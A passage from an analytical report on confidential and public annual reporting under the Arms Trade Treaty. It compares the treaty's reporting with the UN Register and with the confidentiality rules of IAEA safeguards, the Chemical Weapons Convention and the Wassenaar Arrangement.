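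### Does confidentiality defeat the treaty's purpose?

Civil-society groups have objected to confidential reports for years. The Stimson Center's *Mixed Reviews* (2022) lists them among the "troubling reporting practices" that limit transparency in the arms trade, one of the treaty's main aims. According to the Center's factsheets, confidentiality makes it harder to identify good practices, find states that need help, and see how governments interpret the treaty. It also obscures the public record of who arms whom and hinders efforts to spot problematic sales or a dangerous build-up of weapons.

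Reaching Critical Will's *ATT Monitor, Vol. 15, No. 1*, a newsletter published around the treaty's 2022 conference and separate from the ATT Monitor project, goes further. It argues that confidential reports, missing reports and lumped-together figures were jointly undermining the treaty's aims. It quotes an expert who said that less information was available on the global arms trade than in earlier years. The number of public reports gives this some support. There are 57 on 2017, but 51 on 2020 and 53 on 2021, even including those that have arrived late since the newsletter was published. The drop was modest, though, and the number for 2023 is back at 57.

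A government that reports confidentially can say that it has broken no rule, and the Stimson Center acknowledges that the treaty doesn't explicitly require publication. If transparency is meant to build confidence among States Parties, as stated in Article 1, then a report that all of them can read serves that purpose.

This answer deals with some of the harms on Stimson's list much better than others. The Secretariat and other governments can find good practices in a confidential report, or notice that a state needs help. But the public record is lost, so a parliament or a journalist in a third country can't use the report to ask why a particular sale went ahead.

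Problematic sales fall in between. Other governments can see them, but will challenge them only if an official opens the report, recognises the problem and is willing to raise it with a state that may be an ally or a customer. That may not happen often. The restricted area of the treaty's website, which holds the confidential reports, also has a platform for governments to exchange information. According to the ATT Working Group on Transparency and Reporting, nobody has ever used it for that purpose. In the survey that also covered the online reporting tool, governments mostly said this was because they didn't know about the platform or what it was for. Officials may read the reports without using the platform, but much of the published analysis of annual reports comes from outside researchers, who can't open the confidential ones.

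Another weakness in this defence, which matters most for China, is that only the treaty's members can read confidential reports. The Stimson Center's 2022 study named Egypt, India, Israel, Russia, Saudi Arabia and the United States among the large arms traders outside the treaty. A confidential report from China can't reassure India or the United States about China's arms imports, because neither may read it, though both could read a public one.

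In his preface to the study by Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar, SIPRI's director, Dan Smith, says that sharing information on arms reduces misunderstandings between states and allows the public and parliaments to oversee what their governments do. Confidential reports can reduce misunderstandings among the treaty's members, but they can't support oversight by the public and parliaments. The disagreement is therefore largely about whether the treaty was meant to provide for public oversight, and Article 13(3) is ambiguous enough for each side to believe that the treaty supports its position.

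Bromley and Alvarado Cóbar recommend that the secretariats of all such schemes publish everything that states submit. The Arms Trade Treaty's Secretariat could hardly do this on its own while the reporting form lets governments choose whether to make their reports public. The States Parties could remove that choice by changing the form, without amending the treaty. But a government that objected could then leave more out of its report, or stop reporting, without penalty.

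## Does the option of confidentiality bring in reports that would otherwise be missing?

A confidential report keeps information from the public, but that may be acceptable if the government would otherwise have sent nothing. The evidence suggests that the option of confidentiality brings in some reports under the Arms Trade Treaty, perhaps up to a dozen a year. Most of the missing reports seem to be missing for reasons unrelated to confidentiality.

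No controlled comparison exists, because the treaty has never operated without the option. Four of the 53 reports on 2015 were confidential, and every member has had the same choice since. The 2021 reporting form came closest to an experiment, because it required governments to answer yes or no to publication, whereas they could previously leave the box blank. If many governments had failed to report because they had overlooked the option, reporting should have risen noticeably. The submission rate, measured at the first conference after the deadline, rose from 54% for 2020 to 57% for 2021, and the confidential share fell by one percentage point. But the new form only made the option more visible, and many governments were still using older forms.

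A government that lost the option wouldn't necessarily go silent. It might publish the same report, or one with the sensitive items left out.

### The UN Register as a comparison

The UN Register of Conventional Arms has collected reports since the 1990s without a confidential option. The General Assembly created it in 1991 and invites every UN member to report its arms transfers each year. The Register covers seven categories of major weapons, and states may add small arms and light weapons if they can. They may also report their military holdings and what they buy from their own industry. In December 2025 the General Assembly stressed the importance of the small-arms data and called for universal participation, according to the UN Office for Disarmament Affairs' yearly request for reports, *Note verbale UNROCA Reporting Cycle 2026* (2026).

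If confidentiality attracted many reports, the treaty should receive more reports than the Register. It usually does, but not by much. On 5 October 2025, Stohl and Bramlett counted 72 treaty reports on 2024 and 68 Register reports. A year earlier, the Register led by 74 to 72 in reports on 2022, until late reports put the treaty back ahead by 78 to 77. In August 2026, Nijs listed 72 Register reports on 2025, 68 in the UN's database and four more on its website. The treaty had 70, so the Register may be ahead again.

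This is a weak test, partly because the treaty required 113 states to report on 2024, whereas the Register invited all 193 UN members to report voluntarily. Six of the Register's 68 reports came from states outside the treaty (Belarus, Israel, Kuwait, Thailand, Türkiye and Ukraine). Treaty members therefore filed 72 reports under the treaty and 62 with the Register. The legal duty to report could easily explain that difference of ten, even if confidentiality had no effect.

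The two counts also aren't independent. Since 2021 the treaty's form has included a checkbox that lets the Secretariat pass the report to the UN for the Register. The Secretariat passed on 31 of the 80 reports on 2021 and 41 of the 70 on 2025, so treaty reports could account for more than half of the Register's total for 2025. A UN expert group quoted by Stohl and Bramlett found that this had raised participation from regions that sent few reports in the 2010s, particularly Africa and Latin America and the Caribbean. Some of the Register's reports may therefore exist only because the treaty required a government to compile the figures.

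The counts also don't measure how much of the arms trade each scheme covers. UNODA estimates that the Register captures around 90% of the trade by volume, because the largest exporters report fairly consistently. The 2024 data can't have reached that share by October 2025, because the United States, Russia and France were not on the list of states that had reported.

### Confidential to the treaty, public in the Register

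Governments that use both schemes provide better evidence. Of the 22 states that filed confidential treaty reports for 2024, ten also reported publicly to the Register for that year. The table shows what these ten published in the Register, according to Stohl and Bramlett. A dash means that Stohl and Bramlett list no transfers of that kind.

| State | Exports made public in the Register | Imports made public in the Register |
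|---|---|---|
| Albania | – | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons |
| Brazil | Major weapons, small arms | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons |
| China | Major weapons | – |
| Cyprus | Nil report | Nil report |
| Latvia | – | Small arms and light weapons |
| Lithuania | Small arms and light weapons | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons |
| Mauritius | – | Small arms and light weapons |
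| Paraguay | – | Small arms |
| Senegal | – | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons |
| Slovakia | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons | Major weapons, small arms and light weapons |

Some of these governments may have ticked the checkbox on a confidential report, which would put the report's data in a public database. But Stohl and Bramlett counted 36 ticks on public reports for 2024, and Nijs's total for all reports for that year, including some that arrived later, is 41. If the two counts are comparable, at most five confidential reports had a tick. At least five of the ten governments would then have done the extra work of sending the Register a separate report, to publish data on trade that they had kept confidential under the treaty.

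Why they did so is unclear. Stohl and Bramlett wonder whether some governments want to keep their small-arms exports out of public view. That may be true of China, but Brazil, Lithuania and Slovakia published small-arms exports in the Register.

The other 12 confidential reports had no public counterpart in the Register. They came from Antigua and Barbuda, the Bahamas, Barbados, Côte d'Ivoire, Croatia, Georgia, Guatemala, the Maldives, Nigeria, the Philippines, Seychelles and the State of Palestine. These 12, which make up 17% of the 72 reports submitted, seem the most likely to be lost if the treaty allowed only public reports. Without them, the submission rate for 2024 reports, as of October 2025, would have been 53% instead of 64%.

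### Why 12 is only a rough guide

The number at risk could well be lower than 12, because a state can be missing from the Register without objecting to publication. Palestine is a UN observer rather than a member, and doesn't report to the Register. Malta, Montenegro and Slovenia were missing from the Register even though they published their treaty reports for 2024, and Malta had ticked the checkbox. Croatia, Georgia and the Maldives have published treaty reports in other years. The Stimson Center found in August 2025 that about 95% of the 42 states that had ever filed a confidential annual report had also published data on their arms trade at some point, through the treaty or the Register, which leaves about two that never had.

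It could also be higher, because the ten governments in the table didn't necessarily publish everything they had reported confidentially. China published its exports of major weapons, but the treaty also covers its imports and its trade in small arms. If China had to publish all of that or send no report, it might send none. It might instead publish the exports, withhold the rest as sensitive, and still count as having reported.

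Still, governments that report confidentially seem more reluctant to publish. Of the 50 states with public treaty reports on 2024, 47 were also in the Register, compared with ten of the 22 with confidential reports. The checkbox explains only part of that gap. Fourteen governments published their treaty reports without ticking it, and 12 of them were also in the Register. Four of those 12 were bound to appear in both because they had submitted a copy of their Register report as their treaty report. Without those four, eight out of ten were in the Register, compared with fewer than half of the confidential reporters.

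Many governments that restrict their Arms Trade Treaty reports do not report to a voluntary scheme that has no confidential option. This is probably the best evidence that offering confidentiality brings in reports. Some of these governments might not report just because the scheme is voluntary, but it would be surprising if that were true of all of them.

### Paraguay and other late reporters

Overdue reports are confidential more often than recent reports as a whole, of which about three in ten are confidential. Of the 28 overdue reports that arrived between October 2024 and October 2025, at least 15 came from governments that reported confidentially for the years those reports covered: Guatemala, Paraguay, Antigua and Barbuda, Brazil and the Philippines. Another 11 arrived between March and August 2026. About nine of those were confidential, because the percentages that Nijs gave in March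 and August imply that the number of confidential reports rose by nine.

Paraguay may have resumed reporting because it could do so confidentially. It published its reports for 2015, 2016, 2018 and 2019, then fell behind. In 2025 it submitted its overdue reports for 2020 to 2023 along with its 2024 report, and made all five confidential.

Paraguay explains its return differently. In a statement to the treaty's August 2026 conference, Paraguay (2026) attributed its six reports on 2020 to 2025 largely to a new national arms law, which requires computerised, real-time control of the import, transit and possession of weapons. It also praised the Secretariat's regional training workshops, but did not mention confidentiality. In a 2025 statement at the United Nations, Paraguay had also linked its first five reports to implementation work.

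Paraguay has been fairly open about why it restricted its report, though a government might not want to say that it reported only because the public couldn't read the result. *Implementación del Tratado sobre el Comercio de Armas (TCA)*, its presentation to the Working Group in March 2026, explains that the report on 2024 contained all the required information and that the government restricted it to protect sensitive aspects of national security. Each year, the foreign ministry and the directorate that controls weapons decide how far to break down the data, whether to restrict the report, and what to leave out. They do this while preparing the report, after officials have collected and reviewed the figures.

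That order of events fits the explanation about the law and the computer system better. Paraguay first became able to compile the reports and then chose who could read them. Nothing in the record rules out that the ministry would have held the reports back if publication had been the only choice. But Paraguay published its 2024 small-arms imports in the Register. Its treaty report for that year consisted of an import table and a nil report on exports, so at least part of what it restricted was probably public already.

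Paraguay's case suggests that confidentiality may also make reports more complete, since a government that is sure of a limited audience may include information it would leave out of a published report. Counting reports can't measure this effect, and only the Secretariat and other governments could check whether it happens.

### Confidentiality spread, but reporting did not rise

The share of reports that were confidential rose from 8% for 2015 to 35% for 2020. If governments had been using confidentiality mainly to submit reports they would otherwise have withheld, the submission rate should also have risen, other things being equal. Instead it fell from 72% to 54%, measured at the first conference after each deadline.

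The treaty's membership was growing, so the 61 states that owed a report on 2015 are a fairer group to follow. Their submission rate also fell, by about four percentage points between the reports on 2015 and those on 2024. This doesn't settle whether confidentiality brings in more reports, because the option was available throughout. The figures show only what happened as more governments used it, and reporting might have fallen further without it.

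A more direct check is to look at governments that switched from public to confidential reporting. Of the eight that reported confidentially on 2024, seven had sent every report they owed by October 2025, and Paraguay was missing only its report on 2017. So there is little sign that switching made irregular reporters regular. But the record doesn't show when each report arrived, so one or two of the seven may have filled old gaps after switching. Some might also have stopped reporting if they hadn't been able to switch.

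Greece and Finland, which returned to public reporting in 2025, have also sent every report they owed. They evidently no longer needed confidentiality in order to report, whatever their reasons for choosing it earlier.

The option has also failed to bring in many governments. In October 2025, 41 states had not reported on 2024, although any of them could have done so confidentially. Shortages of staff and data would keep a government from compiling even a confidential report. A desire for secrecy is an especially poor explanation for five of the 41 (Estonia, Lebanon, Moldova, San Marino and Suriname), because they had all reported to the public Register for the same year. Lebanon and San Marino had never submitted an annual report of any kind under the treaty.

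## How much detail do the reports give, and can it be checked?

A government can report on time and in public and still leave readers unable to tell who received its arms. The ATT Monitor therefore examines what the reports contain as well as counting them. It calls a report "meaningfully transparent" if it passes five tests, which Marksteiner explained at the 2026 launch, according to the United Nations transcript. The government must

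1. publish the report,
2. break its figures down by type of weapon, so that readers can tell rifles from revolvers,
3. name the states it traded with,
4. state whether the figures are for authorised or actual transfers,
5. give the number of items or their financial value.

A report has to pass all five tests, which are stricter than the treaty's reporting form. The form does not require states to publish their reports or give a breakdown of small arms.

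Transparency ratings measure how detailed a report is, but a detailed report can still be incomplete. Marksteiner named the Netherlands, Poland and the Czech Republic among the world's most transparent reporters. Yet the Netherlands withheld the quantities of several weapons it sent to Ukraine, Poland left out its donations to Ukraine, and the Czech Republic left out its imports from other EU members.

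### From almost half of reports to less than a quarter

For 2024, 26 states (23%) passed all five tests, the lowest share the Monitor has recorded. For 2015, the share was almost half.

Speech-recognition software produced the transcript of the launch, so these figures need checking against written sources. Control Arms' *Twelfth Conference of States Parties to the Arms Trade Treaty* (2026), a written statement from the organisation behind the Monitor, also gives 23%. The ATT Monitor's website confirms that the share is the lowest yet. The count of 26 is consistent with the percentage, since it is the only whole number that rounds to 23% of the 113 reports due. It would be 34% of the 77 reports the Monitor had received.

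The table shows where the other 87 reports were lost.

| Stage | Reports on 2024 | Share of reports due | Lost since the previous stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Due | 113 | 100% | – |
| Submitted | 78 | 69% | 35 |
| Public | 54 | 48% | 24 |
| Meaningfully transparent | 26 | 23% | 28 |

The first three rows use the figures Nijs presented on 27 August 2026. The last row comes from the Monitor, which had an earlier cut-off date. *Arms Trade Treaty reporting on small arms transfers* (Costa and Holtom, 2026), a brief from the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, also gives a total of 77 reports in February 2026. Of these, 24 were confidential, which leaves 53 public ones. One public report may therefore have arrived too late for the Monitor to test it.

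Readers lose the most information to missing reports. They lose slightly more to public reports with too little detail than to confidential reports, because about half of the public reports lack enough detail. A few of the states behind those reports may have had nothing to disclose, since four states published nil reports on both exports and imports, and Marksteiner did not explain how the Monitor scores nil reports.

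The number of reports that pass has barely changed since 2015, while the number due has nearly doubled, so the share that pass has fallen. "Almost half" of the 61 reports due for 2015 would be 27 to 30 reports. The share that pass is the product of three rates: the submission rate, the share of submitted reports that are public, and the share of public reports that pass.

2015: 87% × 92% × about 58% ≈ 46%

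2024: 69% × 69% × 48% ≈ 23%

The submission rate fell by about a fifth, the public share by a quarter and the pass rate by a sixth. So the spread of confidential reporting lowered the Monitor's figure the most, and the loss of detail in public reports lowered it the least. The 58% is only a rough estimate because it depends on what "almost half" meant.

The 2024 figure may still rise a little. Andrea Varisco, who leads the Monitor project, said at the launch that his team re-examines earlier years as late reports come in.

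According to Control Arms, more governments broke their figures down by weapon type and distinguished authorised from actual transfers for 2024 than for 2023. The overall share still fell, which suggests that reports did worse on the other tests. There are three fewer public reports on 2024 than on 2023, and Varisco singled out the problem of states that group all their recipients together.

### What the entries leave out

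Stohl and Bramlett reviewed the 50 reports on 2024 that were public by 5 October 2025. Iceland's report is the clearest example of these failures. It gives only the number of items exported and imported, as has every report Iceland has made so far. Of the 35 governments that publicly reported exports, only Iceland named no destination for any of its exports. Failing to name suppliers was more common. Iceland, Costa Rica, Guyana, Mexico and Panama did not name the exporting state for any of their imports.

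Norway gave the destination of several of its major weapons exports, and of many of its small arms, only as "multiple states". Denmark named the countries for which it had authorised armoured combat vehicles, but not how many each would get. From a total and a list of countries, a reader can't tell whether the exporter divided the vehicles evenly or sent nearly all of them to one buyer.

Sweden marked several fields "classified". For exports of armoured vehicles, artillery and combat aircraft, it gave the number of items and classified only their value, so it still met the official minimum. For small arms exports, it classified both number and value and listed the destinations together. It gave little more than the general type of the major weapons it imported.

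Sweden also gives no unit numbers for its missile exports. According to Costa and Holtom, it has left these numbers out of its reports to the UN Register for decades, but first explained why publicly in the treaty's Working Group. They suggest that other governments use the Working Group in the same way.

Readers cannot tell which of the United Kingdom's figures are for actual transfers and which are for authorised ones. The United Kingdom submitted a copy of its UN Register report with a note that the data reflect both, and did not separate them. The difference matters because, as Germany explained of its own export licences, they set maximum quantities, may run for more than a year and may be extended. Germany also reported both kinds of data, but readers can tell them apart because it gave actual transfers for major weapons and authorised ones for small arms. Belgium likewise labelled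 each type of weapon as authorised or actual.

At least five of the 15 governments that acknowledged withholding information did so for arms they sent to Ukraine. The Netherlands cited its security regulations for not declaring how many F-16 combat aircraft, air-defence missile systems and heavy machine guns it had sent. Belgium withheld the number of its Sidewinder missiles. Australia gave the value of the unmanned combat aircraft it sent, but not the number. According to the Working Group's guidance, the template offers value as an alternative to number so that governments can protect sensitive information without withholding everything. For some other exports to Ukraine, Australia gave neither the number nor the value.

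The Dutch and Belgian entries leave out much less than Iceland's. They show which weapons went to which country and make it clear that a number is missing. Iceland's totals look complete, but they can't help anyone judge whether an export was responsible.

Small arms are the weakest part of the public record. Over the ten years of reporting, Costa and Holtom found seven states that always aggregate their small-arms data and 17 more that have done so at least once. They also found that 49 states had at some point given the model or type of their small arms and 34 had given information on the end use or end user, though neither is part of the minimum. In 2025 a UN expert group recommended that governments include the model or type in their Register reports, and Costa and Holtom suggest that the treaty's guidance could include the same recommendation.

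#### Peru's report

Peru's report on 2024 shows how much detail states can give on the same form. It lists the number and value of each import, broken down by exporting state, state of origin, and make, type or model. In the comments, Peru names the end users or the companies that acquired the weapons. Sixteen states went beyond the minimum for 2024, and Marksteiner picked out Peru's report as the most consistently detailed.

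Peru's report was easier to write than Sweden's in one respect, because Peru had no exports to declare and so no foreign customers to protect. Peru also marked its small-arms imports as both authorised and actual, which may simply mean that everything it licensed arrived. Still, it disclosed what its own buyers had acquired, the kind of information Finland kept confidential in its report on 2023. Norway and Sweden almost certainly have the staff and records to match Peru's level of detail, so lack of capacity is a poor explanation for the gaps in their reports.

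A government can also report only one side of its trade in detail. Mexico gave the make, type, model and calibre of each small arm it exported, but it is one of the five states that named no suppliers.

### Checking an exporter's report against an importer's

The Secretariat has no power to verify reports, so anyone who wants to check one has to compare it with another. In a mirror comparison, a researcher looks for the same transfer in the exporter's report and the importer's. For the Leopard AS1 tank that Australia listed for the United Kingdom in its report on 2023, the check would go like this:

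1. Note the type, number, destination and year in Australia's report, and whether the entry is a licence or a delivery.
2. Open the United Kingdom's report on the same year and look for a tank from Australia.
3. If there isn't one, try the next year's report, because a tank that leaves in December may arrive in January. If the entry is a licence, delivery may take several years.
4. Compare the number and, where both governments give it, the model.
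5. If the entries differ, look for an innocent reason. One government may count a transfer when the item crosses the border and the other when ownership changes, or they may put the item in different categories.
6. Ask both governments about whatever remains unexplained.

For most earlier years, the check would have failed at the second step. The United Kingdom reported no arms imports for 2015 to 2021, although it was among the ten largest importers of small arms in the late 2010s. It began including imports of major weapons in its report on 2022 and imports of small arms in its report on 2024.

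Comparing two governments' reports can show that they disagree, but not which of them is right. It also can't detect a transfer that both governments leave out, so matching reports may still be incomplete.

The choice between authorised and actual data causes trouble even when both reports are public. Of the 22 governments that publicly reported exports of major weapons for 2024, 12 reported only actual transfers. Of the 23 that reported imports, 16 did. If exporters and importers were paired at random, both sides would give actual figures in about 38% of cases:

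12/22 × 16/23 ≈ 0.38

For small arms, the equivalent figure is 30% (17/35 × 27/44). In most other cases, a researcher would compare a licence with a delivery, or with a figure whose basis is unclear.

Some governments leave out imports that they expect the exporter to report. The Czech Republic's import table excludes transfers from other EU members, on the grounds that those members' export tables contain the information. That works only if the other members publish their reports. Slovakia's report on 2024 is confidential, and Austria had not submitted one by October 2025, so at that date no public treaty report showed what either neighbour had sent to the Czech Republic in 2024.

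#### What published comparisons have found

No published study seems to match the treaty's reports transfer by transfer, so the share of entries that agree is unknown. The published comparisons use totals, which are much less informative.

The Monitor added up the public reports on 2024. Marksteiner said they showed about 500,000 exported items of major conventional arms and 30,000 imported ones, along with 1.8 million exported small arms and light weapons and around 600,000 imported ones. She attributed the gap between exports and imports to the many large importers outside the treaty. Members that reported their imports confidentially, or not at all, must also add to it. The figures come from the automatic transcript, so they are best treated as approximate.

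The totals come from different groups of countries, so the gap is not evidence that anyone misreported. But it does limit what mirror comparison could achieve. Even if every imported item in the public reports matched an exported one, importers' entries would cover only about 6% of the major arms and a third of the small arms that exporters reported.

The Small Arms Survey's *Global update* estimates the value of regional small-arms imports in two ways, from what importers report and from what their trading partners report as exports. On the exporters' figures, Europe appears to have overtaken the Americas as the largest importing region in 2024, which implies that the importers' own figures still put the Americas first. The choice of whose reports to use can therefore change a basic finding about the arms trade. The annual value of Eastern Europe's imports grew more than tenfold between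 2019 and 2024, so much of the disagreement may concern arms for Ukraine and its neighbours, but regional totals can't confirm that.

### How many transfers are visible from both sides?

Mirror comparison needs two reports that the same person can read. A simple model shows how missing and confidential reports limit it. Suppose that every member is equally likely to be the exporter or the importer in a transfer, and that one state's reporting has no bearing on another's. The chance that both sides are visible is then the share of readable reports multiplied by itself. For 2024, governments could read 69% of the reports due and the public could read 48%:

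Governments: 0.69² ≈ 0.48

Public: 0.48² ≈ 0.23

The table adds the chance of seeing at least one side, and repeats the calculation for the reports that pass the Monitor's five tests.

| Reports on 2024 | Share of reports due | Both sides visible | At least one side visible |
|---|---|---|---|
| All submitted reports (readable by governments) | 69% | 48% | 90% |
| Public reports | 48% | 23% | 73% |
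| Meaningfully transparent reports | 23% | 5% | 41% |

The share of reports that pass the five tests and the public's chance of seeing both sides of a transfer are both 23% by coincidence.

In this model, missing reports make more than half of transfers impossible for anyone to check, including governments. Confidentiality then cuts the share that outsiders can check from 48% to 23%. Confidentiality matters much less to someone who only wants to know that a transfer took place, because one readable report is enough for that.

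In the model, if the treaty allowed only public reports and about a dozen governments stopped reporting as a result, 66 of the 113 reports would remain, all of them public. The public would see both sides of about 34% of transfers, up from 23%, while governments would see both sides of the same 34%, down from 48%.

#### Why real trade differs from the model

The large exporters report publicly more often than other members do. By October 2025, 14 of the 17 (82%) had published their reports on 2024. If 82% of exporters and 48% of importers reported publicly, the public would see both sides of about 39% of transfers.

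Whether states report is also related to how much they trade and with whom. EU members trade arms with one another, and 18 of the 27 had published their reports by the same date. For trade among them, the model gives 44% (two-thirds squared), though omissions like the Czech Republic's reduce this. Some of the states that never report are very small and probably trade little, so treating each missing report as an equal loss makes the record look worse than it is.

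Two other effects work in the opposite direction. First, the model covers only trade between members, and states outside the treaty file no treaty reports. Even someone with access to every treaty report couldn't find the importer's side of a sale to Saudi Arabia. The same is true of the Dutch F-16s, because Ukraine isn't a member, although it did report to the UN Register for 2024. Second, a readable report may not contain the entry a researcher needs. Iceland's public report counts as visible in the model but is useless for mirror comparison.

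The true figure for trade among members could be above or below 23%. For major weapons, if exports to non-members are included and every item counts equally, the public's share is at most about 6%, based on the Monitor's totals.

Readers have other sources, mostly on exports. The EU publishes detailed data on its members' arms exports every year and released the 2024 data in April 2026, according to its statement on transparency and reporting, *Arms Trade Treaty* (2026). Some national reports also cover more than the treaty requires. Costa and Holtom describe a Dutch report that lists refused export licences with the destination, the goods and the reason for refusal, and a Romanian one that covers arms in transit. These publications could supply much of what European exporters leave out of their treaty reports. They help less with imports, the data that mirror comparison usually lacks.

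### Do governments use the reports that only they can read?

In the model, governments can check about twice as many transfers as the public can, but this helps only if officials compare the reports. There is little public evidence that they do. Wilton Park's January 2026 paper listed the under-use of information among the treaty's problems, and linked the perception that annual reports have limited value partly to the lack of public data.

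There seems to be no published account of a government questioning a transfer because of something it read in another government's confidential report. This is weak evidence that it has never happened, because officials would probably raise such a matter privately and have no reason to publicise it.

Officials have a reason to ignore the annual reports, which may arrive more than a year after a transfer. A licensing officer who wants to know what a buyer has recently acquired, or who has refused to supply it, needs the answer before issuing the next licence. Governments do exchange more current information confidentially. Costa and Holtom point out that EU members, and participants in an export-control group called the Wassenaar Arrangement, tell one another about refused licences in time to inform licensing decisions. They suggest that the treaty's members could use the idle platform on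 their restricted website for the same purpose.

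## How do other control regimes handle data they do not publish?

The Arms Trade Treaty's Secretariat can't check reports, so we can't learn from the treaty's record what a secretariat with inspectors would do with secret data. Nuclear safeguards and the Chemical Weapons Convention both have inspectors, but they differ on whether other governments may read what a state declares. The Wassenaar Arrangement on export controls has no inspectors, but its control list covers lithography machines.

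### Nuclear safeguards

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks that governments don't divert nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Each government signs its own safeguards agreement with the IAEA. INFCIRC/153, an IAEA document, sets out the contents of these agreements for states without nuclear weapons that have joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

Paragraph 5 requires the IAEA to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The IAEA may not publish what it learns under an agreement, or pass it to any state, organisation or person, with two exceptions. It may give specific information about a state to its Board of Governors, on which 35 governments sit, and to staff who need it for their safeguards work, but only as much as its safeguards duties require. Under the IAEA's older safeguards procedures, the Director General decides which other staff may learn a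 commercial or industrial secret.

Paragraph 5 therefore gives a government outside the Board no right to read another country's nuclear accounts, whereas the Arms Trade Treaty lets every member read confidential reports.

INFCIRC/153 also allows the Agency to ask only for the minimum information it needs. If a government regards a plant's design information as particularly sensitive, it can ask the Agency to examine it on the government's own premises. The government then doesn't have to send the information to the Agency, but must keep it available in case the Agency wants to look again.

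#### How the Agency checks the accounts

1. The government divides its nuclear activities into "material balance areas". For each one it measures the material received, produced, shipped, lost and in stock.
2. It reports the figures to the Agency.
3. The Agency verifies them, partly through measurements and observations of its own.
4. For each area, the Agency states how much material is unaccounted for over a given period, and how accurate that figure is.

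The Agency can also compare an exporter's report with the importer's, a check that often fails in the arms trade. When one government exports uranium concentrate to another for nuclear use, and both have agreements of this kind, the exporter must tell the Agency the quantity, composition and destination, and the importer must tell it the quantity and composition. Neither government has to see the other's report.

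Two governments could still agree on the same false figures. The Agency's own measurements reduce that risk, but only once the material is pure enough for full safeguards to apply. Mining and ore processing are outside the system.

If the Agency can't verify that a state has not diverted material, the Board may report this to all IAEA members and to the UN Security Council and General Assembly. Other governments can therefore learn that verification has failed without having seen the accounts.

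#### Publication and leaks

The International Atomic Energy Agency gives the public very little information about the nuclear material under its safeguards. It may publish summarised information only if its Board of Governors decides to do so and the states directly concerned agree, so any of those states can block publication of even a total.

Paragraph 5 has no procedure for leaks, but a government that believes the Agency has leaked its secrets can use the general rules on disputes to demand consultations, take the question to the Board, and finally go to arbitration. Each side names one arbitrator, and those two elect a third as chair. The tribunal's decision binds both sides. INFCIRC/153 also allows claims for damage under international law. A government could presumably bring one over a stolen industrial secret, though it might struggle to prove that the secret came from the Agency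 and not from the plant's own staff.

The IAEA's duty of secrecy is part of its agreement with each state (Article 5(a) of the model agreement), so the Agency owes it directly to the government that signs.

### The Chemical Weapons Convention

The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague carries out the Chemical Weapons Convention, and its inspectors visit both military and civilian sites. It shares far more with other governments than the IAEA does. Under the OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, which is part of the Convention, every member must routinely receive the data it needs to be sure that the others are complying. These data include

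- each state's initial and annual declarations, which cover chemical weapons, the facilities that made them, and relevant civilian industry,
- general reports on the results and effectiveness of verification,
- any other information that the Convention requires the OPCW to supply to all members.

A government may classify its declaration as confidential, but the other members still receive it. The confidentiality policy of the OPCW (2017) has three levels of classification:

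| Level | Effect of unauthorised disclosure | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted | Would harm the Convention, or the interests of a state, company or person | General verification reports, routine confidential letters |
| Protected | May cause substantial damage | Inspection reports, unpublished information about production processes |
| Highly Protected | Would cause serious damage | Samples from inspected sites, plans of a site, lists of customers with the quantities each bought |

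The government that submits a declaration chooses which of the three levels to give it. The level determines how carefully recipients must store and handle the document, but every member receives it, whether it is Restricted or Highly Protected. The policy describes the members' need to see compliance data as "unconditional".

Customer lists are different, because inspectors normally need them only during a visit. OPCW rules let the plant keep such papers on site and show them to inspectors there, even though they are the most commercially sensitive records. If the plant does this, the OPCW has no copy to classify or distribute to other governments.

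The policy forbids governments from using classification to hide a violation. It also lets inspectors include information in their preliminary findings over the inspected government's objection if, after consulting that government, they still consider the information relevant to compliance.

#### Rules for OPCW staff

OPCW staff may see confidential data only if their work requires it. The OPCW must give a state at least 30 days' notice before an employee gets access to confidential information about activities there. Staff sign secrecy agreements that cover their employment and the five years after it, and the Annex forbids them to disclose confidential information even after that. The OPCW must record each time a staff member consults a confidential file. Where verification allows, it must also store the information in a form that doesn't directly identify the facility.

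Protecting unpublished data requires staff. The OPCW has an Office of Confidentiality and Security to supervise its confidentiality rules and a separate oversight office to audit them.

#### What the OPCW may publish

The Director-General may publish general information about how the Convention is working, such as blank declaration forms or a summary of the inspection programme. Information about a particular state can be published only if it is unclassified and the state has requested or agreed to its release. Declassifying a document doesn't make it public, because publication needs separate approval. Governments have a similar veto under the Arms Trade Treaty, but most don't use it.

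#### What happens after a breach

The OPCW's rules on leaks are much more detailed than paragraph 5. The Director-General must open an investigation if there is enough reason to suspect a breach, or if any member alleges one. During the investigation, the Director-General may suspend a staff member or cut off their access to certain information.

The investigation ends with a report in two versions. The people and governments directly involved receive the full version, and any other member can ask for one without the confidential material. If the investigation takes more than three months, those due to receive the full version should get an interim report, except the people under investigation.

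OPCW staff who leak confidential information face disciplinary measures. Former staff may lose financial entitlements or be barred from working there again. For a serious breach, the Director-General may also waive a person's immunity so that a national court can hear the case.

If a government leaks, the consequences are milder. It must cooperate with the investigation, name on request the individuals to whom it gave the information, and take appropriate legal action at home. The Director-General can ask the Executive Council, a smaller body of member states, for further action, but the policy lists no penalties for governments comparable to those for staff. This is a weakness in a system that sends every declaration to every member, because most of the people with access work for governments.

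Disputes between a government and the OPCW over a breach of confidentiality go to a Confidentiality Commission of 20 people, four from each of five regions. The commission tries mediation first and, if that fails, issues a report with non-binding recommendations. Two governments in dispute with each other can agree to accept a binding decision.

Under the Annex, the OPCW is also not liable for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. A chemical company that loses a trade secret this way therefore has no claim against the organisation and would have to persuade its own government to complain.

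### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The Wassenaar Arrangement began work in 1996, after governments had dissolved COCOM, a Cold War group that controlled exports to the Eastern bloc. The Arrangement's *Basic Documents* (2015) list 41 members, including the United States, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea, Russia and Ukraine. India has since joined. As SIPRI explains, such groups make all decisions by consensus, and their rules are politically rather than legally binding. Each government applies the rules through its own laws.

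#### The entry for lithography machines

The members publish their control list, and European Union law reproduces much of it. The European Commission's *List of Dual-Use Items Referred to in Article 3 of This Regulation* (2025) implements the Wassenaar controls along with those of several other groups. ("Dual-use" items have both civilian and military uses.) The entry for lithography equipment is 3B001.f. In the wording of the European Commission's *Corrigendum to Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2022/1* (2022), it covers machines that expose a wafer step by step, or by scanning it, if they

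- use light with a wavelength shorter than 193 nanometres, or
- can print features of 45 nanometres or smaller.

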